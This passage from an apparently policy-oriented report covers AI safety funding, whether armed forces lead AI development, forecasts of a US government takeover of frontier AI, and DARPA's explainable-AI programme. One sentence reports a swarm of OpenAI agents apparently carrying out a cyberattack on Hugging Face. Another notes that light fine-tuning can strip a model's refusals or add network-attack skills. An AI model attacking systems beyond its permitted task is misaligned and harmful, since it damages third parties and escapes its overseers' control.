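People who think safety is neglected often cite ratios like this one, which are easy to overinterpret. Capital spending buys data centres, chips and other equipment that companies will use for years, much of it to serve existing customers. Spending on alignment research goes largely to salaries, and there is little reason to expect it to match the cost of a worldwide building programme. The safety figure also excludes the companies' own safety research, even though their total investment includes some chips that will run safety experiments.

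The ratio cannot show how much safety research would be enough. That depends on what more research would achieve, which Jones tried to model. In most of his simulations, it was worth spending one per cent of US GDP, which is more than 500 times the subtotal. Even a hundredth of that sum would exceed the subtotal plus company spending of twice the subtotal. But his answer could also be zero if research does little to reduce the risk, and comparing budgets cannot show whether it does.

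The ratio does show that the industry could afford much more. A levy of 0.1% on those companies' capital spending would raise $725 million, enough to more than double the subtotal. By comparison, proposals like Jones's chip tax look cheap, though they may have other problems.

### Money, people, computing power or access?

The shortage differs by institution. CAISI is short of money. The NIST plan, the House committee and Obernolte all proposed more than it gets, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including universities and trade groups, asked Congress to increase funding for NIST's AI work. Academic researchers also seem to be short of money, though the evidence is weaker. The Alignment Project had far more applicants than grants.

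For Resolution, people seem to be at least as scarce as money. Coefficient Giving made about a third of the grant depend on hiring and computing needs, which would make little sense if money were the only constraint. MATS Research likewise found a shortage of senior researchers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, described the same problem in government, where experts who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to recruit them for limited "tours of duty", and told the July hearing that this "does require resources".

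So safety research is short of people partly because it is short of money. Resolution says it pays well above what non-profits and universities do, though it can't match the shares that frontier developers give their staff. Higher pay can move a researcher from a company to a public institute fairly quickly. But if that researcher was already working on safety, the field becomes more independent without gaining any researchers, and training new senior people takes years.

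Computing power is easier to buy. MacKenzie reports in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* that Congress provided $30 million in fiscal 2026 for the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computers and data for all kinds of AI research. Safety researchers have to share these resources with everyone else. They will probably need more computing power if AI takes over more of the research, as Resolution intends, because each additional experiment would then require more computing time than human time. A government that wanted to spend a large sum on safety quickly might do best to start with computing power.

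A university team with a £200,000 grant can study public models, but it can examine an unreleased frontier model only if the developer agrees. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary too, and according to Transformer, no frontier company or federal agency has a legal duty to act on its advice. Transformer also reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. AISI's larger budget may explain some of that difference, since both bodies test frontier models and AISI has more people to do it, but the companies also choose what to put in those documents. AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, so even with another £120 million, its work will depend on developers continuing to give it access.

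## Are armed forces and intelligence agencies the main developers of AI?

AISI and CAISI have to ask companies for access because companies train and own the most capable models. For several decades, though, the American armed forces funded most of the country's AI research, and Tomasik wrote in about 2013 that the armed forces might already be secretly ahead of Google. If a military laboratory led today, outside safety researchers would have very little influence on the systems that matter most.

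### The years of military money

Companies and a charity funded the earliest work on AI. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of public support for computing, begins its account of AI with two papers on chess-playing machines that Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, wrote in 1950. In 1956, a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the workshop, mostly for the academics' salaries, and companies paid their own employees to attend.

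The armed forces began funding AI at about the same time. The Air Force paid for nearly all the work on the Logic Theorist of 1956, a program that proved theorems in logic and that many people regard as the first successful AI program. At MIT, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project in 1957 through a spoken agreement with the director of a military-funded laboratory. They got a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch, and agreed to supervise some of the laboratory's graduate students. IBM had also supported early AI research, but its interest declined, and an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for the field.

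In 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, then called ARPA, began funding AI on a much larger scale through a new computing office. It supplied most American support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s. J. C. R. Licklider, the office's first head, justified the spending by arguing that AI was a key to better military command and control. In practice, researchers had a free hand for the first 10 to 15 years. Project MAC at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives.

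So even at the height of its influence, the military was mainly a funder. Universities employed most of the researchers and chose many of the problems. This is a good precedent for public funding, because ARPA kept paying for basic research after IBM had lost interest, and people far outside the armed forces benefited. LISP, which McCarthy developed at MIT, influenced later programming languages such as Java, whose users never paid for the original work.

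The arrangement also made researchers dependent on one patron. The National Research Council found that federal agencies provided the vast majority of university research money in computing, so a laboratory that lost favour at the Pentagon had few other sources of funding. The agency's support moved from basic research towards military applications, a shift that Congress encouraged in 1973. The Stanford Research Institute's robot, Shakey, produced lasting work on planning and machine vision, but the project still came under heavy criticism when its funder began to expect something different.

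### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In 1983 the agency, by then called DARPA, tried to steer AI research much more closely. Japan had announced a large state programme to build intelligent "fifth generation" computers, and American officials saw it as a threat to their technological lead. DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about $1 billion over ten years. According to Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, the planners imagined a machine that would carry out ten billion instructions per second and see, hear, speak and think like a human being. (An ordinary phone is now faster than that.)

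The plan resembled the Apollo moon programme. Separate teams would develop chips, computer designs and AI software, and DARPA would combine the results into working systems. The Army was to get a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy software for managing battles. *Computer technology*, an *Issues in Science and Technology* review of Roland and Shiman's book, describes these projects as a way to win the services' support. By 1985 DARPA had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions. Half were in industry and the rest in universities and government laboratories.

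The programme never combined its parts into a thinking machine. By the late 1980s people inside it were complaining about integration, organisation and communication. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, cut AI funding severely. He thought the agency should "surf" on technologies that were about to take off, and he did not believe AI was one of them. Later government programmes emphasised supercomputers for large simulations, including those of nuclear weapons.

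Some of the narrower work succeeded. The self-driving vehicle and a sister project at Carnegie Mellon University laid much of the groundwork for today's driverless cars. A logistics program called DART helped plan military transport for the 1991 Gulf War. By one widely repeated estimate, DART had saved as much money by 1995 as DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. This estimate is hard to check because it depends on what the same planning would have cost without DART.

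Whether the initiative is evidence that governments cannot build advanced AI depends on why it failed. If the cause was bad organisation, a better-run state project might have worked. The independent writer Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, suggests instead that it was too early and that the bottlenecks may have been insurmountable. The initiative relied on expert systems, which apply rules that people have written down, and nobody could write down the enormous amount of common sense they needed. Gwern's explanation seems better, because private companies that sold expert systems also ran into trouble in the late 1980s, even though they had different managers and no Pentagon bureaucracy.

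DARPA continued to invest in AI. Its strategy presentation (DARPA, 2018) listed a new campaign, AI Next, with more than $2 billion for research and military capabilities. But the balance had shifted toward private companies. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $21 billion on research and development of all kinds in 2018 alone.

### Who builds the leading models now

The leading American models come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None of the best-known general models comes from a military or intelligence laboratory. The companies own or rent most of the computing power and employ most of the people who know how to train these models. The government struggles to hire such people even for testing, as Kratsios told Congress.

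The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes the department's computing resources as "fragmented, disconnected" clusters of chips that different offices bought as they needed them. The largest publicly known government machines belong to the Department of Energy. El Capitan, which it uses mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, has about 44,000 processors that can also train AI. Elon Musk's company xAI had a cluster of about 100,000 comparable chips in Memphis in 2024, and companies have built much larger ones since.

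The department wants to change this. Most of the $46 billion it wants for government-owned, or "sovereign", AI infrastructure would buy computers and data centres. That effort includes a $29.5 billion plan for supercomputers and data centres secure enough for highly classified work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, also lists $6.8 billion for integrating commercial AI and AI that the department has developed itself. The drone figures in the table come from the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

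| Request for fiscal 2027 | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | $46.0bn | data centres, supercomputers and mobile computing units |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4bn | classified |
| Pace Setting Projects | $0.5bn | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance |
| Drones and defences against them | $53.6bn | weapons, supplies, operators and protection of bases |
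| Other autonomous and remotely operated systems | $20.6bn | attack drones, robotic aircraft and similar equipment |

The table's entries add up to more than $120 billion of "military AI", but about three-fifths of that is for drones and related equipment. These machines may contain sophisticated software, and the armed forces and their contractors may well be the main developers of that kind of AI. But most of the safety debate concerns a different kind of AI, general models that can write code, plan research and hold a conversation.

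These figures are also requests. Congress doesn't vote on defence AI as one sum, so any enacted total depends on what people count. The sovereign infrastructure programme had no money in the enacted budget for fiscal 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. The administration put the $46 billion in a $350 billion package that could pass the Senate by a simple majority. Congress had not approved the package as of mid-October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). The House had proposed a package of only $60 billion, largely for munitions and the costs of current conflicts.

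Senate appropriators want to move nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular defence budget. MeriTalk lists missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions as the priorities for regular funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress needs steady annual increases, and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve it. A huge one-off purchase of computers is hard to reconcile with that view, so the Pentagon may get far less than it asked for.

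The full $46 billion would be only about 6% of what the four big technology companies planned to invest in 2026. It would still buy a great deal of computing power, and a government doesn't need to outspend the whole industry to train one frontier model. The budget document mentions a "strategic training core" but doesn't explain what the department would train on it. The Pentagon would become a frontier developer if it trained a new general model, but not if it just adjusted models it had bought.

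The department is also starting to finance the private industry. It has discussed lending about $5 billion to Fluidstack, a cloud company that works with Google and Anthropic, according to 凤凰网's *美国国防部拟向AI云计算公司Fluidstack提供50亿美元贷款，强化本土数据中心供应链* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. The loan would strengthen the American supply chain for data centres. Some deals made by the department's lending office can give the government a right to shares, so it could own part of the AI infrastructure without developing any AI.

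### Buying a model and building one

In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The combined maximum of $800 million is less than 2% of the sovereign infrastructure request, and the department could spend much less. The contracts covered AI for national security tasks, but the companies kept training the underlying models for all their customers.

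Companies offer some versions of their models specifically for the state. In 2024 Microsoft made OpenAI's GPT-4 available to American intelligence agencies on a network with no connection to the internet. In 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that refuse less often to work with classified material. A company trained the models in both cases, although news of a "military model" can suggest that an agency built its own.

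A developer builds a general model by training it on an enormous quantity of text, code and other data, then training it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. This takes huge amounts of computing power and a large team with experience of what goes wrong. An agency that adapts the finished model might train it a little more on intelligence reports, which takes a tiny fraction of the computing power, or it might connect the model to a classified database without changing it.

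One way to tell a developer from a customer is to ask what would happen if the supplier stopped working with it. A customer with its own copy of the model could keep using it and even improve it for particular tasks, but couldn't produce the next generation. The Pentagon has some experience of this dependence, since it and Anthropic later fell out over how the military could use the company's models.

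Adapting an existing model can still matter a great deal for safety. A small amount of extra training can remove a model's refusals or give it a new specialism, such as attacking computer networks. An agency could therefore create a dangerous system even if its own AI development is far behind the frontier.

### Could a secret project be ahead?

Public budgets and contracts can't show whether armed forces or intelligence agencies are developing frontier AI in secret. A better test is what such a project would need and whether outsiders would notice.

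The cluster xAI built in 2024 gives a rough lower limit on the resources needed to compete with leading AI companies. Its hundred thousand chips, at about $30,000 each, cost about $3 billion. Each chip used around 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so the cluster needed about 150 megawatts, as much as roughly 125,000 American homes. A project to match the leading companies in 2026 would need several times more chips, money and power.

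Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train advanced models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. A government would struggle to produce its own in secret, because a leading chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and relies on equipment from a few specialised suppliers. The government could instead buy chips through a cloud company. Nvidia sells millions of chips a year, so it could hide 100,000 in a large commercial order. A million would be much harder to hide from Nvidia's other customers, who compete for the same supply, and from investors who study Nvidia's sales.

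Outsiders can usually tell that a large data centre exists, because its substations, power lines and cooling equipment show up in planning documents and satellite photographs, but they can't see what runs inside it. Its location doesn't show whether the work is military either. Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon leases land on its bases to private companies for data centres, so a data centre on a base may serve ordinary customers. A commercial data centre may also do classified work, and the Pentagon's own plan includes some capacity that contractors would own and run.

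The American intelligence budget was about $106 billion in fiscal 2024, and the government publishes little more than the total. A project costing $10 billion a year would take up almost a tenth of the budget. The government could hide it from the public, though some members of Congress would have to know. The chips in the 2024 cluster cost more than the $2.4 billion for classified "AI-Enabled Deterrence", so that item alone could not buy a frontier computing centre, though it could rent one for a while.

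Governments can go decades without acknowledging such spending, even when some of it is visible. The United States founded the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs its spy satellites, in 1961 and didn't officially admit the office existed until 1992. By then, journalists had known about it since the 1970s, and the public could see its rockets launch.

Probably only a few thousand people in the world have helped train the largest models, and many of them know each other. If a hundred of them took jobs they couldn't discuss, their former colleagues would notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing in Western journals. A similar lack of papers would reveal less now, because frontier companies already keep much of their research private.

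A secret project could also get ahead through better ideas. Mathematicians at Britain's GCHQ worked out public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, a few years before academics did, and the agency kept it secret until 1997. They needed little more than pencil and paper, whereas AI researchers generally have to run big experiments to find out whether a training method works for large models. An agency could hide a clever method, but it would still need a lot of chips to build a better model with it.

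The Pentagon's public actions are also some evidence that it doesn't secretly have the best model in the world. If it did, it would have less reason to buy from four companies, ask Congress for $46 billion of computers and describe its existing ones as a mess. This evidence is fairly weak, because secret programmes keep information from most officials, including those who write budgets. Missing records are weak evidence too. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman to write the history of Strategic Computing and promised them access to its files, but they never got all of them. Roland did not think there had been a cover-up; the staff just couldn't see why historians wanted the documents.

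These considerations make it very unlikely that a large secret American project has stayed ahead of the companies for years. It would have needed to hide its purchases, its people and its results while competing with firms that could spend more. A smaller project is much harder to rule out. An agency could use a few thousand rented chips to train a company's model, or one that anyone can download, for espionage or cyberattacks. It could also work inside a frontier company with the management's agreement, and outsiders would see only the company's usual activity.

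### China

The Chinese state has more power over its companies, but China's leading models also come mostly from private firms. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for DeepSeek's research. Alibaba, an online shopping and cloud company, makes the Qwen models, and the start-up Moonshot makes Kimi. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has closer ties to the state. It began at Tsinghua, a public university, and has taken money from city governments' investment funds. State-owned China Telecom has also trained large language models, but they are less prominent.

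State funding is strongest further down the supply chain. The third round of China's national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. The Pentagon wants almost exactly the same amount for AI infrastructure, but the Chinese money is for the whole semiconductor industry and may take many years to spend. Beijing also set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan in 2025. These funds let officials influence what companies do without a ministry having to train a model.

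China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to move technology, people and equipment between civilian and military organisations. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the 2010s and has chaired the commission that oversees it. Some American officials infer from the policy that any Chinese AI company is in effect part of the military. In January 2025, for example, the US government restricted exports to Zhipu because it said the company was helping to modernise China's armed forces. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

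The inference goes too far, because a government that already had full use of private technology would hardly need a national strategy to obtain it. But a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and a company would find it very difficult to refuse a direct request. A private Chinese developer is therefore less able to resist its government than an American one might be, even if the government had no part in creating the model.

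Judging by its purchases, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, looks more like a customer for AI than a frontier developer. It publishes many of its tenders, and its AI suppliers include state arms companies, universities and small private firms. In 2024 it emerged that researchers with links to the PLA's Academy of Military Science had built a military chatbot from Llama, a model that the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. They would probably not have used Llama if they had had access to a better Chinese military model. Published tenders understate how much the PLA uses commercial models, because it can download some of them without issuing a tender.

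China could hide a large military AI project more easily than the United States in some respects, because its journalists have less freedom to investigate and its local officials would be unlikely to publish inconvenient planning documents. The main constraint is chips. American export controls have limited China's supply of the best chips since 2022, so a large military project would have to take them from the companies that produce the country's strongest models, or use weaker Chinese-made chips. A large secret Chinese lead is therefore improbable, but this is less certain than in the American case because outsiders know less about how many chips China has and who uses them.

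### How much of the premise survives

The dilemma's third premise was that the state does much of its AI work through military and intelligence bodies. In the United States, this is true of what the state buys. The Pentagon has asked for 4,600 times as much for AI infrastructure as CAISI receives in a year, and far more than the $5 billion that the government has pledged for AI in science. But the Department of Energy, NIST and the National Science Foundation also have AI programmes.

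On the available evidence, armed forces and intelligence agencies are not the main developers of advanced AI. In the United States, they only ever were in the loose sense that the military provided most of the funding. McCarthy and Minsky relied on the military for a room and a keypunch, but the Pentagon now relies on companies for AI models. The $46 billion could reduce that reliance if Congress provides it and the department also hires people who can train a frontier model from scratch.

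## How likely is a government to take over the development of advanced AI?

Companies lead AI development now, but a government could take control before anyone builds the most powerful systems. Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025) estimated how likely this is in the United States in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

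### The 2025 workshop

The two researchers gathered six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy for a three-hour online workshop. Between them, the specialists had worked for the Pentagon, the CIA, IARPA, a national laboratory and two large AI companies. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then read each other's forecasts under pseudonyms, looked at data on past technologies, discussed their disagreements and revised their forecasts. They did not have to reach agreement, and the organisers averaged the final forecasts.

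The forecasts were about a system the organisers named "AIR-10", which would make leading teams working on AI algorithms ten times faster. In principle, one could test whether a system meets this standard by giving some teams ten weeks without modern AI and others one week with the system. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which teams had used it.

A project counted as government-led only if the government decided whether and when to start and stop developing the model, and received the finished model to use as it saw fit. A company's project would not count if the president could halt the training run but never received the model, or if the government took the finished model without having controlled its development.

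Participants gave an average chance of 34% that a government-led project would build the first AIR-10, assuming that someone in the United States builds it by the end of 2035. The policy specialists averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Each participant also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the estimate of a perfectly rational forecaster with all the available information. On average, these ranges ran from 11% to 61%.

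| Form of the project | Chance | A reason to expect it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% | The government can draw on many companies' staff without picking a winner | Rival companies may work together badly |
| Contract with one company | 9% | The company gets money and legal protection for work it wants to do anyway | Congress may be slow to pay |
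| Government laboratory from start to finish | 4% | The government could ban private AGI research and hire the researchers | Its laboratories are far behind in talent and computing power |
| Nationalisation during development | 4% | A sudden disaster could force quick action | Staff may resign in protest |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | A military rival may make a breakthrough | Companies are already trying to build AIR-10 |

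About two-thirds of the 34% comes from consortia and voluntary contracts. Nationalisation and legal compulsion, which are closer to what most people would call a takeover, add up to only 7%.

The economist Sebastien Laye misread these numbers when he wrote, in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), that the workshop had confirmed that a new Manhattan Project was "not feasible". Participants thought a government-led consortium was the most likely form of state project, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney give the Manhattan Project as an example of one. Laye preferred an AI programme similar to the government's Covid-19 vaccine programme, with the government setting targets, funding some research and coordinating computing power. That would probably not meet the workshop's definition, because companies could still decide when to train their models.

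The discussion changed few minds. Participants' first forecasts predicted their final ones very closely, so the 34% is an average of views that stayed far apart. Around the same time, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 13% chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI". That question used a different threshold, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is another reason not to rely heavily on either.

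### The chance of military control

If a government did lead a project, participants gave a 46% chance that the Pentagon or an intelligence agency would make most of the decisions about developing and using the system. Four of them reasoned that national security would be the main motive for the project, so a security agency would be the natural choice to run it. Others pointed out that the Department of Energy has more supercomputers, and that military control might exclude the foreign researchers the leading companies depend on.

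Multiplying the two figures gives the chance that the first AIR-10 comes from a project under military or intelligence control:

$$0.34 \times 0.46 \approx 0.16$$

The 16% is conditional on someone in the United States building AIR-10 by 2035. If the chance of that were 50%, the overall figure would be 8%. The 16% is also the product of two group averages, which can hide disagreement. The specialists' averages (40% and 53%) give 21%, while the forecasters' (28% and 40%) give 11%. Even if the 46% were exactly right, the range of 11% to 61% for a government-led project would give a product between 5% and 28%.

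The 16% estimate also leaves out several routes to military influence, because it covers only one specific arrangement. An agency might instead buy a finished system and adapt it, use legal powers to take a copy, or lead the development of a more powerful successor. The chance that the military has a powerful AI system to use is therefore much higher than 16%.

### How often governments controlled past inventions

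Another approach is to look at how often the US government has controlled important technologies. Anderson-Samways compiled a list of such technologies from 1886 to 2023, including the computer and the first synthetic virus. By one count, the government controlled about 28% of them, meaning that it could make at least half of the important decisions about their development and deployment.

| Technologies | Number | Under US government control | Share |
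|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| From the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| From peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Would cost over $1 billion at today's scale | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

Tension with China and the cost of frontier models are both reasons to use the higher figures. But the groups are so small that one different outcome among the eight expensive technologies would have changed that group's share to 25% or 50%.

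The coding is also open to question. The aeroplane gets a zero because the Wright brothers didn't work for the government, but Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman built aircraft to government orders in the Second World War. The decoding of the human genome also gets a zero, although the US government started the Human Genome Project and paid for much of it. If each is one entry on the list, changing both to full government control would raise the 28% to about 35%.

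This objection matters for AI because the likelihood of a government takeover depends on which stage counts as the invention. If the first neural networks were the crucial step, the government's chance to control AI passed decades ago, but if it is a huge training run in 2030, the question is still open. The coding can be defended on the grounds that nobody knows which stage will matter for AGI, so a list that mixes stages is a fair approximation. That defence is reasonable for a rough average, but mixing stages makes small differences between groups hard to interpret.

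Workshop participants saw a newer data set of 35 American innovations, with much higher rates of government leadership. The government led 40% of general-purpose technologies, 57% of those with both civilian and military uses, 63% of ambitious scientific projects, and 78% of megaprojects, but only 23% of past AI breakthroughs. Weighting the five categories equally gave a 59% chance of a government-led AIR-10. This is higher than the 28% partly because the newer data left out inventions from abroad, which the US government was never likely to control. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts after seeing the data, but the group's forecast still ended up far below 59%.

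They were probably right to hold back. Governments tend to run megaprojects because few others can afford them, but the biggest technology companies now spend on that scale. Government employees also finished about four-fifths of the government-controlled technologies in the older list, while few government employees today could finish a frontier model.

### "The Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a government project is inevitable because superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, could decide wars. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

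Aschenbrenner's argument is mainly about how officials will react. In his scenario, improving models convince scientists, executives and officials that AGI is near. Then something frightens them, such as an AI system that hacks critical infrastructure, or proof that China has infiltrated an American laboratory. Officials conclude that a start-up can't protect its models from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command something so powerful. Aschenbrenner also thinks a state project would handle the dangers better than competing companies would, but his prediction doesn't depend on that.

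Aschenbrenner expects the government to act late. In early 2020 American officials played down Covid-19, and within weeks Congress had committed more than 10% of GDP to the response. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. These examples show that a government can change course quickly, but he picked them for that reason, and governments have ignored plenty of other warnings for decades.

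In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. It proposed long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which would not require the state to own them. The recommendation was not binding, and two years later Congress has not created such a programme.

### Control without ownership

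Many people who expect the government to become much more involved doubt that it will bring AI development into a single government-run project. They expect "soft" nationalisation, in which officials add controls one at a time as their worries grow. The government might begin by requiring reports on large training runs and placing inspectors inside companies. Later it could license training, approve customers or appoint directors. It would take full ownership only if these measures failed.

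Cost is one obstacle to full ownership. Nvidia alone was worth about $3 trillion in 2024, roughly a tenth of US annual output, and the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Google's and Meta's AI laboratories are also hard to separate from the rest of their businesses. The law is also an obstacle. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised it. Officials might also worry that, without competition between companies, America would lose its lead in AI.

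These objections are strong against buying the whole industry, but weaker against a narrower takeover. The government wouldn't need to buy Nvidia to control one training run. It could take over a single team and its model, or sign a contract that gave it the final say. Congress could also authorise a seizure in an emergency.

Another objection is that the government can get a military advantage from AI without controlling its development. Electricity is essential for making tanks and missiles, yet the armed forces buy most of it from private suppliers. A B-2 bomber depends on an open industrial base and a few secrets near the end of production. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversees so much of their supply chain. If AI is more like electricity than nuclear weapons, an agency can buy a general model and keep only its own data, tools and plans secret.

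The comparison works for a model that needs a lot of adaptation before it is useful in war, but less well for one that could plan and carry out a cyberattack with little help. A spy could steal such a model, unlike a power station, by copying its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The government would then have a reason to protect the companies' data centres and vet their staff, but it could do both without deciding when to train the next model.

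Aschenbrenner's prediction is broader than people often assume. He wrote that the project need not be "literal nationalization" and might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. That overlaps with soft nationalisation, so a new defence contract could appear to confirm both predictions. The merger of the leading companies and the move to a secure site are better tests of his prediction, because soft nationalisation requires neither.

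### The Genesis Mission

When the White House launched the Genesis Mission, its programme for applying AI to science, it compared the mission to the Manhattan Project. But the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a "scientific platform", and the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. The latest large awards, worth $159 million, fund work on fusion energy, quantum computing, semiconductor design and scientific software.

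The Genesis Mission relies for much of its AI on the companies that a government takeover would displace. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists pledges of AI tools and computing from eleven firms, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. These pledges don't give the Department of Energy a say over when the companies train their frontier models, so the mission does not meet the workshop's definition.

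The Genesis Mission is also small compared with the Manhattan Project, which cost about 0.3% of US output over 1943–45. The same share today would be more than $90 billion a year. The $5 billion federal commitment is far smaller than that, and smaller still than the trillions Aschenbrenner expected. The mission's director, Darío Gil, has complained that it is "limited by funding". FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for work related to the mission.

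The Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI infrastructure is closer to the scale of a Manhattan Project, at about half the equivalent of one year's spending on the original. If the department used the money to train a frontier model, that would be much better evidence of a coming government takeover than anything in the Genesis Mission.

### What officials have done so far

In July 2026 there was something like the frightening demonstration that Aschenbrenner expected. A swarm of OpenAI's agents probably carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, called the incident concerning but doubted that regulation would have prevented it. In BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*, he opposes the government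 nationalising AI companies or owning part of them, and says, "We don't want government to get in the middle." His view matters especially because his department would be an obvious choice to run a military AI project.

Even modest controls have met resistance. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) describes an order that invites AI companies to let officials examine their strongest models up to 30 days before release. Trump had planned to sign a version with a 90-day window in May, but cancelled after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks called him to object. The version he signed in June is voluntary. It fits soft nationalisation better than "The Project", but the government still can't require a review and is a long way from deciding when training starts and stops.

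The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction and arguing that oligarchs shouldn't control it. Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control, always with the same arguments. He may be right, but that doesn't show that the arguments are wrong this time. The Trump administration has no fixed objection to state ownership, since it took 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Trump has also shown interest in public stakes in AI companies, mainly as a way to share their profits.

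These events are a reason to go somewhat below the workshop's 34%, especially if AIR-10 arrives before 2029. A government project that doesn't yet exist would have little time to overtake the companies, and the officials who would have to start it say they don't want to. The reduction should be small, because several participants expected China to prompt a government takeover, and the government has not yet had to react to a Chinese system that is clearly better than the American ones. Policy could also change after Clayton's Super Intelligence Force reports, which is due in early 2027, or after the presidential elections of 2028 and 2032, which both fall within the forecast period.

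## What has happened when defence and intelligence agencies sponsored safety and security research?

If the Pentagon or an intelligence agency ran an AI project, it would also control the project's safety work. Such agencies have paid for research on AI's flaws for about ten years and influenced civilian cryptography for about fifty, which provides some evidence of how they treat this kind of work.

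### Explaining a model's decisions

DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI (XAI) from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) gives the programme's goal as helping users to understand, trust and manage AI systems. A typical user would be an intelligence analyst deciding whether to follow up a computer's recommendation. DARPA took its test problems from intelligence analysis and autonomous systems.

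Turek, who managed the programme in its later years, reports in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that about 12,700 people took part in the experiments. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. They improved performance only if the task was hard enough, and the effort of reading them sometimes made people do worse. In one study, radiologists who saw examples of how a system had classified other scans were better at predicting the system's answer than at diagnosing a collapsed lung. So an explanation can help users predict a system's answer without helping them judge whether it is right.

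*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes an experiment in which ordinary users played a version of the strategy game StarCraft II and chose when to let an AI helper take over. The players had good reason to learn the helper's strengths and weaknesses, but the researchers struggled to explain such a technical system in plain language.

DARPA's researchers published their papers and collected their software in a public toolkit. The Pentagon still uses part of the toolkit in a programme for testing AI, according to *CDAO JATIC*, a page by Kitware, the contractor that maintains it.

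### Inputs that fool a model

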